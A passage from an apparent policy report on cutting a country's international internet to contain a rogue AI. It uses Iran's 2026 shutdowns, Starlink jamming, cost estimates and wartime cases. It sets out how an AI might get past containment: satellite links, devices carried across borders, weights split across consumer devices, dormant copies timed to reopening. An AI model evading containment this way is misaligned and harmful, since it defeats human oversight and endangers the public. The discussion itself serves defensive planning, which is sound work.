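A government would therefore need test devices inside the country, on every provider's fixed and mobile lines, that keep trying to contact servers it controls abroad. Staff at those servers would record anything that arrived, including packets whose replies never reach the test device. The tests should cover both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses. They should also cover universities' separate connections, since Iran's universities came back online for several hours on January 9, the day after the cut began.

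Gateway operators can also count the traffic on each cross-border line. If the AI may have taken over a router, they can't trust that router's figures, but a separate device that reads a copy of the light in the fibre would give an independent count. The timing of traffic can also hint at its source. Madory noticed that from January 13 the small amount of traffic reaching TIC's own network rose and fell with the time of day. He thought it probably came from approved people or services that used TIC as a relay. Unexplained traffic that rises and falls with office hours probably comes from people, though an AI could easily imitate the pattern.

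### Links that never touch the gateway

Satellite dishes are the hardest links for a government to close. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, began accepting connections from Iran after the 2022 protests, without an Iranian licence. Activists smuggled in many of the terminals, and The Independent's *How Iran is ‘jamming’ Starlink satellites to stop horror of protest crackdown* puts the number in the country at around 50,000, with some estimates above 100,000.

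When Iran cut its other connections on January 8, it also began to jam Starlink by drowning out the satellite navigation signals that the terminals use to work out where they are. Mint's *Iran using Russian tech to jam free internet services* relays a Forbes report that the jamming disrupted 30% of Starlink's traffic at first and later up to 80%. NetBlocks described the service as "patchy, but still there". Tehran Times' *Iran develops countermeasures against Starlink* reports that an Iranian official later also gave a figure of about 80% and said that Iran had other methods besides jamming navigation. Neither 80% figure comes with a published measurement, and one may repeat the other.

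Jamming of this kind makes video calls unusable but does much less to stop short messages. If each packet independently has an 80% chance of being lost, a program that sends the same one-packet message 20 times has about a 99% chance of getting at least one copy through.

Starlink could cut off its terminals much more effectively than the jammers, because it can locate them and switch them off remotely. It has already disabled more than 2,500 that were operating illegally in another area. Iran has asked for the same since 2023 through the International Telecommunication Union's radio regulations board. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic* sets out the board's decisions. In March 2026 the board found that Norway, which registered the satellite system with the union, was breaking its obligations, and strongly urged Norway and the United States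 to have the terminals disabled at once. The United States had already told the board that it was exceeding its powers. The board also concluded that it had no authority to suspend the system's frequencies. Tehran Times' *Iran protests Norway’s inaction over unauthorized Starlink operations* reports that Iran's foreign ministry summoned the Norwegian ambassador over the terminals in October.

Iran failed largely because neither Norway nor the United States wanted to help it silence protesters. A friendly government facing a rogue AI might get the terminals switched off within hours if it had agreed on the procedure with the company beforehand. It would need a similar agreement with every other satellite operator. Services that connect satellites directly to ordinary phones will make satellite connections harder to find, because they don't need a dish.

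Near a land border, phones can also connect to masts in the next country. North Koreans near China have long used smuggled Chinese phones this way. The neighbouring government could ask its operators to reduce the power of the masts or redirect them, but that would leave some of its own citizens without service, and the government might be busy dealing with the same AI.

Every user the government exempts leaves a gap in the cut, and the number of exempt users tends to grow. Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that Iran extended unrestricted SIM cards from senior officials to some professions under public pressure, while the wartime cut was still in force. Officials trying to contain an AI would face the same pressure from hospitals, exporters and newspapers, and most of the requests would be reasonable.

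Finally, people carry data across borders on their devices. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, but the worm could spread on USB sticks. It also needed no further instructions, because its makers had built the whole plan into it. An AI could write a similarly self-contained program and hide it on an unwitting traveller's phone or laptop. Customs officers have no practical way to check every device for such a program.

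### How much a small leak can carry

The time to move a file across a link is

$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

where *S* is the size in bytes and *r* the speed in bits per second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At 100 megabits a second, which a good home line or satellite terminal can manage, that takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. If jamming reduced the speed to a fifth, it would take four and a half days.

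Solving the formula for speed gives the largest leak a government could tolerate. The last column of the table shows the average speed at which the AI would take exactly 30 days to bring in each item.

| What the AI wants to move | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Speed that takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 3 megabits a second |
| Small compressed model | 15 gigabytes | 20 minutes | 46 kilobits a second |
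| Agent program without a model | 1 megabyte | Under a tenth of a second | 3 bits a second |
| Short message | 1 kilobyte | Under a thousandth of a second | Practically zero |

These speeds are totals for all the links the AI can use. The ten compromised phones in the earlier example, at ten megabits a second each, would together bring in a large model within a day. Even a very small percentage of normal traffic can be a lot of data. On the day after Iran's January cut, Cloudflare still measured a little under 0.01% of the usual peak. If a country's cross-border traffic normally peaks at five terabits a second, 0.01% is 500 megabits a second, and an AI that had all of it could move a terabyte in four and a half hours. A traveller carrying a one-terabyte drive on a four-hour flight would move the same amount slightly faster.

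How tight the cut must be therefore depends on its purpose. To keep out a large model for a month, gateway staff could leave some approved services running if they held each one to a low speed and watched the total. Iran's January cut might have been enough for this if approved users' phone connections had been slower. Keeping out a small model for a month takes a near-perfect cut, because one could get through at 46 kilobits a second, which is slower than an old dial-up modem. Stopping messages takes a perfect cut, which no government can count on when there are satellite terminals in the country.

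The same applies to the instructions that a model abroad sends to agent programs inside the country. A leaky cut would still limit how many of these programs the AI could direct at once and how quickly they could send back stolen files. It would also protect hospitals and power companies from most direct attacks, because an attacker would first have to find and use one of the remaining links.

### Searching the country's own machines

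Data centres are the natural place to start looking for copies that arrived before the cut, because a large model needs several powerful processors working together. Nobody has published an account of such a search on a national scale. It would probably begin with a list of every machine that could run a large model. Operators would match the jobs on these machines with customers' accounts, ask customers to confirm that the jobs are theirs, and look for processors drawing power for no known reason.

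Searching disks for the AI's weights would be of limited use. Investigators can compare a file with a digital fingerprint of the model, but changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, and an AI could also encrypt the file or split it up. If the AI runs on an open-weight model, many customers will have the same weights for legitimate reasons. The agent program, its instructions, and records of what it has done are better evidence. Investigators would want to copy a suspicious machine's memory before switching it off, since memory may hold the only unencrypted version. They would then wipe the machine and reinstall its software from a trusted source.

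The cut can help investigators find planted programs. A program whose model runs abroad will probably keep trying to contact it, and the gateway can record the packets it discards. But every phone and laptop in the country will also be trying to reach foreign services, so investigators would have to look for foreign addresses that a few machines keep trying to reach and that no known service uses.

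Suppose the search finds nothing. If a share *f* of the country's machines contained a copy, the chance that *n* randomly chosen machines would all be clean is about *e* to the power of −*fn*, which falls to 5% when *f* is 3/*n*. So if inspectors check 3,000 of a country's two million servers at random and find no copies, they can be 95% confident that no more than about one server in 1,000 has one. That still allows for 2,000 copies, or 4,000 if the inspection misses half the copies it comes across. To be 95% sure that there isn't a single copy, they would have to check 1.9 million servers, even with a perfect test.

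Inspectors can improve these odds by checking the most likely machines first. But they would also have to look beyond servers, because small models can run on pooled television boxes in people's homes. Even OpenAI, which had to search only its own machines, overlooked one running version of its model for six days.

Dormant copies are the hardest to rule out. Gruetzemacher describes how one could return. Before the cut, the AI splits its weights across many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program with the passwords to all of them. The program monitors the news, and when reports suggest that the authorities are relaxing their measures, it collects the pieces and restarts the AI with a prompt the AI wrote in advance. He concedes that a model spread over so many devices would be very slow and need a great deal of computing. But it is quite plausible that a program could monitor the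 news, so a month without activity during the cut may only mean that the copies are waiting for it to end.

One proposal is to have another AI do the searching. Vermeer suggested a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down and delete rogue ones, and a "digital vermin" AI that would spread quickly and compete with them for computing power. Gruetzemacher thinks both would be more useful for removing a contained AI than for containing it, since neither immediately deprives the rogue system of networks or power. He worries that a hunter would probably need as much freedom as the AI it was hunting. A closed border would at least help confine the hunter if it went wrong, but the government would still have released a second system that breaks into its citizens' devices.

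### When is it safe to reconnect?

Gruetzemacher's rule is to remove the threat before relaxing containment. He applies it most strictly to an AI that resists control, in which case each measure should stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. After an accident, in which systems were merely setting each other off, operators can reset connections quickly. Even then, he suggests that computers restart in a "safe mode", with limited functions, while technicians check them. AI data centres might have their own version of safe mode.

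A single country can't fully meet this standard, because it can't remove the copies abroad. Under a strict reading, it would have to keep its border closed until every other country had removed its own copies. Gruetzemacher recognises that the only sure methods are to leave the containment in place indefinitely or to replace the network and computing equipment. He doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival.

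A more practical test is whether another week of isolation would prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose a renewed outbreak would do as much harm as 500 days of isolation. Another week is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an outbreak by more than 7/500, or 1.4 percentage points. It could easily do so in the first weeks, while companies are repairing the flaws the AI used and inspectors are still finding copies. Once the searches have stopped finding anything, it probably won't, unless the situation abroad is improving quickly. The government would therefore need regular, honest reports from the countries it has cut itself off from.

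### Iran's return on May 26

Iran's second reconnection shows that a government can be divided over when to end a cut. According to VOA's *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country*, President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered his communications minister to restore access on May 26, and a deputy minister promised that everyone would be online within 24 hours. The Revolutionary Guards and other hardliners objected, citing continuing threats to security. An administrative court suspended the order, but the connections came back anyway.

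Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka saw the share of reachable test addresses jump from about 2% to about 10.5% within 18 hours. About 430 address blocks changed at all five test locations, which suggests that somebody lifted the restriction centrally. The researchers did not run these tests before the shutdown, so the figures don't show how much of the normal network returned.

The Associated Press reported two days later that connectivity was at about 86% of its earlier level by NetBlocks' measure, while Kentik put traffic at only about 40%. NetBlocks' figure measures whether devices can connect, and Kentik's measures how much data they move. Iran's heavy restrictions on YouTube and Instagram don't explain the gap alone, because they were already in place before January. Slow and unreliable service probably explains part of it. Some online businesses had also closed, and others were only beginning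 to return.

In an AI emergency, the 86% would matter more. The AI needs a working connection, and low speeds would do little to protect a country that had most of its machines back online. Officials who judged their exposure by traffic volume would think the border was still more than half closed.

### Reopening in stages, or staying partly closed

A government worried about an AI should lift the cut in stages rather than all at once, as Iran did in May. It could begin with a few approved services, then let people open connections to other foreign sites, and only later allow foreign machines to open connections to domestic ones. It could keep limits on speed and large transfers throughout.

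The pause between stages should be long enough for a new outbreak to become visible. If a single copy of the AI gets in and the number of copies doubles daily, investigators who would notice it at about 100 copies would need almost seven days. If the number doubles every six hours, 40 hours would be enough. A slow or dormant copy would go unnoticed under any such schedule, which is a reason to keep the gateway's records and the tested instructions for a new cut even after the last stage is complete.

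The alternative is to leave part of the isolation in place for good. Iran has done this to some extent. Months after the reconnection, a government spokesperson admitted that agencies still slowed the internet at times because of wartime conditions. A 2026 report by Freedom House, an American nonprofit, describes a "two-tier" internet in which a small group has open access and most people do not, according to VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%*. Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, has called the blocks a failure and complained that VPNs had destroyed the state's control of the online world, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Iranischer Vizepräsident erklärt Internetsperren für gescheitert*. An AI could use VPNs too, so a permanent block that ordinary people get around every day would offer little protection from it.

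Some lasting measures would be easier to defend, such as a register of cross-border links, a check on very large transfers from unknown servers, and a rule that critical systems accept no connections from abroad. None of them requires a list of privileged people, and each could lapse unless parliament renewed it. Messages and small programs would still get through, as they would under a much harsher regime.

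If the government reopens in stages, it should announce the first one prominently and keep it very small. A dormant program waiting for news of the reopening might then start up while most of the border is still closed and investigators are watching for it.

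## What shutdowns have cost

Whether a cut is worth making depends partly on its cost, the *C* in the earlier inequality. The available figures come from shutdowns that governments ordered during protests, wars, elections and school exams, and they vary widely. Two widely used methods give estimates that differ by a factor of 21 for a single day without the internet in India.

### How many shutdowns there are

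The digital rights group Access Now and its partners documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in their annual count for 2025, up from 304 the year before (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026, *Rising repression meets global resistance*). Myanmar had 95 and India 65. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 cases. At the end of the year, 75 shutdowns were still in force.

The count includes blocks on a single app and depends on how researchers separate one event from another. For Russia in 2025, Rosson and Anthonio list 19 shutdowns. *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, by the VPN review website Top10VPN, lists 57 and cites a Russian monitoring group's estimate of more than 600 local incidents in the summer alone. Complete blackouts made up less than half the hours of disruption Top10VPN recorded worldwide.

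Few of these events resemble national isolation. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the development of the internet, tracks national shutdowns separately from regional ones and from blocks on particular services, and lists Iran's January cut as national (Internet Society, 2026). *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (West, 2016), a Brookings Institution study, has the most useful count of national shutdowns. It found 36 among 81 disruptions of all kinds in the year to June 2016. Those 36 lasted 19.7 days in total, or about 13 hours each on average. Iran's two shutdowns of 2026 lasted about 103 days, five times as long as all 36 combined.

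Most of the shutdowns West counted were brief, as an emergency shutdown to contain an AI might be, but far more is known about the harm from Iran's.

Shutdowns can also affect other countries. One in Cameroon in 2025 disrupted connections in the Central African Republic. A country like Germany would risk doing similar harm to its neighbours if it stopped carrying their traffic.

### Four ways to estimate the loss

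Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook commissioned, estimates the losses from shutdowns using published research on how economies grow as internet use rises. It puts the daily loss per 10 million people at $23.6 million in a highly connected country, $6.6 million in a moderately connected one and $0.6 million in a poorly connected one. Deloitte warns that these figures may be too high for very short shutdowns, because the underlying research covers long periods.

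West's method, usually called the Brookings method, starts from the size of the economy. For a national shutdown, the loss is

$$L = Y \times \frac{t}{365} \times s \times (1 + m)$$

where *Y* is annual GDP, *t* the length of the shutdown in days, *s* the internet economy's share of GDP and *m* a multiplier of 1.54 for knock-on losses. West estimated that a week without the internet would cost the United States at least $54.1 billion. He calls his estimates conservative because they leave out lost taxes, lower worker productivity and damage to business confidence. But the formula also assumes that the internet economy produces nothing during the shutdown and that none of the lost business comes back afterwards. The multiplier is also doubtful. It comes from a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports 1.54 jobs elsewhere, which West applies to money.

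NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST) lets anyone estimate the cost of a shutdown in seconds. It uses the Brookings method for most of the world. For sub-Saharan Africa it uses a method from CIPESA, an African internet policy group, which NetBlocks says accounts for informal economies. NetBlocks describes the results as rough estimates. The last data update it lists, from November 2021, brought the economic figures up to 2020.

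The Internet Society's NetLoss model estimates the economic effects of shutdowns statistically. In *Net Loss*, Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024) compared 92 countries over several years to separate the harm a shutdown does from the harm done by the riots or fighting that prompted it. They predicted shutdowns from factors such as past shutdowns, elections and a government's technical ability to cut the internet, then looked at how GDP, unemployment and foreign investment changed with the predicted shutdowns. This method relies on the strong assumption that elections and technical ability affect the economy only through shutdowns. The current version (Internet Society, 2025) replaces technical ability with a record of past shutdowns, which seems worse because countries with past shutdowns have often had unrest that harms their economies directly. Tagat and colleagues say their results are correlations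 and do not prove cause.

The same paper also supplies the Indian comparison. COST put the loss from a one-day shutdown at $1.43 billion, and the paper's own method put it at $67.9 million. But a table in the paper's appendix gives $8.0 billion. The main text treats the model's result as a fall in GDP of 0.003 percentage points per day, while the appendix treats it as 0.3% of annual GDP, a hundred times as much. The appendix version is hard to believe, because 0.3% of a year's GDP is more than the whole economy produces in a day. Even scaled down to reflect the 43% of Indians who were online, the loss is nearly half of a day's output.

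The current NetLoss formula is also flawed because it multiplies the loss by the share of the year's shutdowns that were of the same type. In the Internet Society's illustration, national and regional shutdowns made up 35% of the total, and ten days without the internet cost India an estimated $83 million. If the share had been 70%, the estimate for the same ten days would have doubled. The Internet Society's *NetLoss Calculator* also treats national and regional shutdowns alike, so its estimates can be badly wrong for a large country where most shutdowns affect a single district.

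Cost estimates are also hard to compare because they convert currencies differently. NetLoss adjusts GDP for local prices, which makes India's economy look about three times as large as at market exchange rates.

Most of the organisations that publish these estimates campaign against shutdowns or have a commercial interest in the subject. Alp Toker, who founded NetBlocks, told Index on Censorship that the tool exists because "financial figures make authorities listen". These motives are a reason to check the figures against losses that companies record, though they don't make the figures wrong. Kreitem's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns* suggests doing this with telecoms firms.

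### One day and 30 days in a rich country

Deloitte's example is a highly connected country with 60 million people and a GDP of $45,000 per person, much like Britain at the time. The country's total GDP is $2.7 trillion a year, or $7.4 billion a day. The Brookings formula can be applied to the same country using West's figure for the internet's share of GDP in either Germany or Britain.

| Method | One day | 30 days | Share of output |
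|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | $141 million | $4.2 billion | 1.9% |
| Brookings, with Germany's internet share (4%) | $752 million | $22.5 billion | 10% |
| Brookings, with Britain's internet share (12.4%) | $2.3 billion | $70 billion | 31% |

Losing the internet is unlikely to hurt Britain three times as much as Germany. The gap probably has more to do with what counts as the internet economy. West's data cover spending and investment related to the internet, so they leave out a factory that sells nothing online but cannot order parts without the internet.

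NetLoss would give a far lower figure, about $2.2 million a day or three cents for every $100 of output, with the values from the Internet Society's Indian illustration. That is too low to be credible for a country whose shops and offices use the internet all day.

For a cut of a day or two, Deloitte's figure is probably the best of these, because much business can wait. For a month, the Brookings figure with Germany's share seems more realistic. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the threat is real and expect a cut to prevent 60% of the harm. At Deloitte's cost, a one-day cut would be worth making if the AI could do more than about $2.4 billion of damage. At the Brookings cost, a 30-day cut would be worth making only if the potential damage exceeded about $376 billion. A brief cut would therefore be much easier to justify than keeping the country offline while officials investigate.

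### Estimates for Iran, Russia and Myanmar

Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, gave a local newspaper a cost estimate for the wartime shutdown in April 2026, and the Associated Press reported it. The table compares his estimate with the costs that two of the methods imply for Iran. The Deloitte figure applies the firm's rate for moderately connected countries to 90 million people.

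| Estimate | Loss per day | Loss over the 86-day wartime cut |
|---|---|---|
| Kolahi, direct losses | $30–40 million | $2.6–3.4 billion |
| Kolahi, indirect losses | $60–80 million | $5.2–6.9 billion |
| Deloitte's 2016 rate | $59 million | $5.1 billion |
| Tagat and colleagues' appendix | $2.4 billion | $205 billion |

Kolahi's and Deloitte's figures are of the same order of magnitude, while the appendix figure is again far too high. The Associated Press reports that communications minister Sattar Hashemi said about 10 million people, roughly one Iranian in nine, have work that depends on the internet. The shutdown could have hurt all of them, but the figure doesn't measure how many lost their income. American and Israeli strikes, inflation and a blockade of Iranian ports were damaging the economy at the same time, so nobody can precisely separate the shutdown's share of the damage.

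Top10VPN used COST to estimate that shutdowns cost Russia $11.9 billion in 2025, out of $19.7 billion worldwide. About $3.7 billion of Russia's total came from a restriction that let only about the first 16 kilobytes of many Western websites load. Top10VPN counted this as an outage because most sites became unusable, but calls the result a high-level approximation. Russia also accounted for most of the record worldwide total of $24.6 billion in 2022. Because the method multiplies by GDP, a year's total depends heavily on whether a large economy restricted its internet.

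*Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, gives a more direct estimate for Moscow, where the authorities partly shut down mobile internet in March 2026. It reports preliminary estimates that the city's businesses lost about 1 billion roubles ($12.5 million) a day. OSW thinks the true cost may be several times higher, because firms also had to pay to adapt. Small and medium-sized firms suffered most, since they depend on online contact with customers and cannot adapt as quickly as large companies. Moscow has about a tenth of Russia's population, so the reported loss is roughly 90 cents per resident per day. Deloitte's rates for a complete internet shutdown work out at 66 cents in a moderately connected country and $2.36 in a highly connected one.

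Myanmar's shutdowns have lasted for years. Tagat and colleagues cite a World Bank figure of nearly $2.8 billion in losses from February to December 2021. Over a third of the companies surveyed for the same report said limited internet access had severely constrained their operations. Top10VPN also put the 2021 loss at $2.8 billion. The two figures are so close that one may come from the other, so the match should not count as independent confirmation. For 2025, Top10VPN put the loss at $1.9 billion.

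### Why a long cut may cost more per day

In the Brookings and NetLoss formulas, a 30-day shutdown costs 30 times as much as a one-day shutdown. In practice, a customer who cannot order a washing machine on Monday may order it on Tuesday, but after a month will have bought it elsewhere or done without. Suppose a shutdown stops $100 million of business a day, and 80% of that business comes back after a one-day shutdown but only 20% after a 30-day one. The one-day shutdown then costs $20 million and the 30-day shutdown $2.4 billion, or 120 times as much.

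Deloitte also expects long or repeated shutdowns to push firms towards more expensive suppliers and to discourage investment. Expired certificates and missed software updates would add to the loss.

Losses can also continue after the connection returns, and none of the formulas includes them. A gamer in Isfahan told the Associated Press that he had lost much of the audience he had spent years building on YouTube and Instagram. He said many people who made a living from online content had changed jobs or sold their equipment.

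Some costs fall with time as people find substitutes. Top10VPN stops counting losses from a social media block after a year because it assumes users have moved to other platforms. But foreign customers and suppliers have no obvious domestic substitutes, so this applies less to national isolation.

The models also probably underestimate the harm a shutdown would do in rich countries, because they are based on data from places where fewer people depend on the internet. In Tagat and colleagues' data, GDP per person averaged about $7,500 in countries with shutdowns and $23,300 in the others. The countries with shutdowns had 660 secure internet servers per million people, compared with 18,727 in the others. In Deloitte's examples, a shutdown costs 0.4% of daily GDP in a poorly connected country and 1.9% in a highly connected one. Those figures are from 2016, and firms have since moved much more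 of their work to cloud services.

### What people lost

The money estimates leave out most of what a shutdown does to people. A woman in Tehran told the Associated Press that for months she had barely been able to speak to her sons, who live abroad. Phone lines were also down at times. People who could find a connection paid up to about $7.50 per gigabyte, roughly 100 times the normal price, and VPNs became too expensive for many. Exempting hospitals and banks from the shutdown would not have helped these families.

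Evidence on medical care is more limited. West notes that Egyptian hospitals lost access to online information in 2011. In March 2015, Pakistan ordered operators to switch off mobile service within five kilometres of a military parade, which affected a major hospital and an airport near Islamabad. He does not report whether either disruption harmed any patients.

Cross-border payments are especially vulnerable. A domestic network can keep card terminals working but cannot bring in money from relatives overseas. Deloitte puts such transfers to developing countries at more than $430 billion in 2015. A family that relies on a monthly transfer might manage without it for a few days but not for three months. People who work online for companies abroad would stop being paid, and a government would struggle to compensate them without knowing who they are.

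The gravest harm is that shutdowns make it easier to kill people unseen. Rosson and Anthonio report that by February 12, 2026, more than a month after Iran's first shutdown began, 7,002 killings in the crackdown on protests had been confirmed and more than 11,730 cases were still under investigation. During the killings, the shutdown stopped witnesses from sending pictures abroad that might have put pressure on the government to stop. It did not cause the deaths, and nobody can say how many there would have been without it. Rosson and Anthonio also linked 70 shutdowns in 2025 to grave human rights abuses, meaning there was evidence of violence such as murder, torture or rape at the same place and time.

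A shutdown to contain an AI would cut off evidence in the same way, even if the government ordering it was sincere, and a local police force or army unit could take advantage of that. Giving independent journalists and human rights monitors a working link abroad would reduce this danger, but gateway staff would have a few more connections to watch.

### What domestic preparation buys

Iran's domestic services worked much better during the wartime cut than in January, when even the main news agencies' websites became unreachable, according to the Internet Society's tracker. Users of the national network still complained of poor service and heavy censorship during the wartime cut, the Associated Press reports. Kolahi's estimate is for the wartime cut, when the country still had much of its domestic internet. A full blackout of the same length would almost certainly have cost more.

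None of the four methods has a category for a cut that leaves domestic services running, so we have to assume how much keeping them running would save. In the example's rich country, a full blackout costs $752 million a day if we use Germany's internet share. If domestic services preserved 60% of that value, preparation would save about $450 million a day, or $13.5 billion over 30 days. If the country expected one five-day cut every 20 years, the saving would average about $113 million a year. That could pay for backup systems in hospitals and tests of essential services, but probably not for moving the whole economy off foreign clouds.

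The calculation leaves out lives saved because ambulances and hospitals could still communicate. It also leaves out a political drawback, which is that the better a country can manage without foreign connections, the less pressure its leaders are under to restore them. Egypt's government restored service in 2011 after a five-day shutdown that cost an estimated $90 million. Iran's government, which had a domestic network to fall back on, kept its second cut in place for almost three months.

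## Isolation in wartime

A country at war has more reason than usual to fear attacks over the internet, but disconnecting would also do more harm, because soldiers, emergency services and people under bombardment all use the network. Iran and Russia have shut down networks during recent wars, while Ukraine has worked hard to keep its own connected. All three were fighting human enemies, so any lessons about a rogue AI are inferences.

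### Iran's two wartime cuts

Israel began bombing Iran early on June 13, 2025, and Iranian internet traffic started to fall at about 10:30 that morning. Miaan Group's *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), written with ASL19 and IODA, reconstructs what followed. A second round of restrictions on the evening of June 17 lasted about six hours on two large mobile networks. A near-total cut began the next afternoon and lasted about 62 hours, until the morning of June 21. Service then partly returned, and was back to normal on June 25. Internet Society's *Limited internet in Iran* puts the whole disruption at 11 days and 22 hours.

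An Iranian government spokesperson said the country shut down its internet in 2025 because cyberattacks were disrupting banks and critical infrastructure, and because many enemy drones were "managed and controlled via the Internet". Bloomberg's *Iran Shuts Down Internet in Bid to Tackle Mounting Cyber Attacks* (2025) reports that the communications ministry also accused the enemy of abusing Iran's networks, and that the blackout extended to telephones.

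Worldcrunch reports that cyberattacks did hit banks, government servers and military infrastructure in the days before the cut. That explains why Iran acted, but it doesn't show that the cut helped. Judging that would require counts of successful attacks before, during and after the cut, which none of these accounts gives. Even those counts would be hard to interpret, because full service returned just as the fighting stopped. The cut plausibly blocked some attacks from abroad, but it would have done little against malware that was already on Iranian machines and needed no further instructions.

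The drone explanation is weaker. Iran's deputy communications minister, Ehsan Chitsaz, said that a downed drone had used an independent satellite link, which restrictions on the domestic internet could not affect. Deccan Herald's *Shutting down the web won't shut out spies* also argues that curbing the internet has little effect on Israeli intelligence.

The harm to civilians is easier to establish. Iran blocked Google Maps, and some people got lost while trying to flee. It also blocked one-time passwords sent from abroad, so people could not sign in to secure messaging apps they had not used before.

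The cut that began on February 28, 2026, did similar harm for much longer. After 120 hours, NetBlocks measured connectivity at about 1% of normal. AFP's *Iran's internet blackout longest nationwide shutdown on record* (2026) reports that the cut had lasted 864 hours by April 5, which NetBlocks called the longest nationwide shutdown on record. Before some air strikes, the Israeli military published warnings telling civilians which areas to leave. Kasraie reports in *Iran war* (2026) that many people did not get them in time because of the shutdown.

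Iranians also found it harder to learn what was going on. According to *Iran's Digital Darkness*, by the pseudonymous Dabir, even official domestic news sites were very difficult to reach in the first days. Reporters struggled to check anything. State television falsely claimed that Iran had shot down American F-35 fighters, and several outlets published photographs of the wrong woman after reports that the wife of Iran's supreme leader had died. There is no public evidence that the second cut reduced cyberattacks or air strikes. In June 2026, a ministry official said Iran would not impose blackouts again, even in a crisis (Washington Examiner, *Iranian communications official says internet blackouts are over*, 2026), but that promise has not yet been tested in a crisis.

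### Russia's shutdowns against drones

Russia has cut mainly mobile internet, region by region, and has usually left fixed lines on. The official reason is that Ukrainian drones can carry SIM cards and use phone networks to navigate or communicate with their operators.

Na Svyazi, a Russian monitoring project that relies largely on users' reports, counted 11,903 shutdowns between May and December 29, 2025 (Kohanets, *Russia Recorded Nearly 12,000 Internet Shutdowns Since May 2025, Report Says*). On the worst day, August 20, they affected 75 regions. Russian Election Monitor's *Internet Down, Voting On* (2026) puts the rate at about 2,000 a month since mid-2025. The VPN provider Amnezia recorded far fewer, with 80 incidents in 36 regions between September 15 and October 20, 2026 (Pedler, *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, 2026), although local monitors listed restrictions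 in 59 regions on a single day in that period. The projects evidently count different things, so the exact number means little, but shutdowns are plainly routine.

The shutdowns multiplied after June 1, 2025, when Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with more than 100 small drones and hit over 20 aircraft. Meduza's *Mapping Russia's internet blackouts* (2025) says that operators guided the drones through mobile networks. Mikhail Klimarev of the Internet Protection Society, a Russian digital rights group, told The Insider that this was untrue, because military airfields have barely any mobile coverage.

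The Insider's *Russia shut down mobile internet 200 times in May and June* compared 200 shutdowns between May 1 and June 18, 2025, with reported drone attacks. Only 78 coincided with an attack, and 26 of the affected regions had no reported drone activity. Critics see this as proof that drones are a pretext. UNN's *Russia massively restricts mobile internet across the country, citing security*, which relays claims from a Ukrainian government body, points to a shutdown in Kamchatka, 7,500 kilometres from Ukraine. But officials may have been acting as a precaution, and distance does not rule out a drone threat, since one of the bases Ukraine struck in June was in Irkutsk, in Siberia.

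The figures on drone strikes show no obvious benefit from the shutdowns. Before they spread, a Ukrainian research group counted 23 successful strikes in March 2025 and 11 in April. It then counted 21 in May. Military reports indicate at least 15 more in the first 18 days of June, a rate of about 25 a month. The head of a Russian drone company claimed that drones had "stopped hitting their targets", which is hard to reconcile with these counts. However, Ukraine may have been launching more drones, and without launch totals, it is unclear whether a smaller share got through.

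A more basic difficulty is that drones have other ways to find their targets. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told NBC News that many Ukrainian drones have several methods of navigation, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. He added that a drone thrown off course might hit civilians. A pro-war Russian blogger complained that Ukraine had simply switched to satellites. An AI that lost one connection could likewise look for another, although this is an inference.

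Klimarev also explained why officials keep shutting down the internet. When no drone arrives during a shutdown, the shutdown seems to have worked, even though there may have been no drone on its way. A government that cut its international internet connections to keep out a rogue AI, and then saw no sign of the AI spreading inside the country, could easily make the same mistake.

During Russia's internet shutdowns, card payments fail, taxi apps stop working, and parents can't remotely check their diabetic children's blood sugar. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reports central bank data linking the shutdowns to greater use of cash. Euronews' *Russia's internet shutdowns push state firms back to landline phones* (2026) describes another return to older technology.

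The most serious side effect of a wartime shutdown is that people may miss warnings of attacks. In *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks*, Antoniuk (2026) describes a 2025 strike on a factory in Izhevsk that killed three people and injured 35. No siren sounded, and residents could not read warnings on Telegram because mobile internet was down. Na Svyazi believes a warning could have saved the people killed, though this cannot be proved. In Cheboksary in September 2026, some people received no alerts and others received dozens of identical ones.

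Russia put its emergency ministry's app on the list of services that stay available during shutdowns, but the app's notifications may still not arrive because they pass through Google systems that are not on the list. Such foreign dependencies would matter even more in a full border cut, when fixed lines would lose access to Google too.

### How Ukraine stayed connected

Ukraine's network survived because it was spread across many companies. The country had more than 5,000 internet providers when Russia invaded in 2022, according to The Record's *A month into the Russian invasion, Ukraine is still mostly online*. Stagni (2022) cites research that found no single network whose loss would cripple the rest.

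Aben (2023), in *The Resilience of the Internet in Ukraine*, compared routing data from shortly before the invasion with data from just over a year into it:

| | January 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian networks | 1,781 | 1,677 |
| Foreign networks they depended on | 112 | 99 |
| Of these, Russian | 48 | 21 |
| Links to those foreign networks | 662 | 600 |

Ukraine's internet exchange points stayed in service, which kept domestic traffic inside the country. Ukraine had been reducing its dependence on Russian networks since 2014, so it did not suddenly lose its main paths abroad when Russia invaded in 2022. The remaining Russian suppliers all seemed to serve occupied territory.

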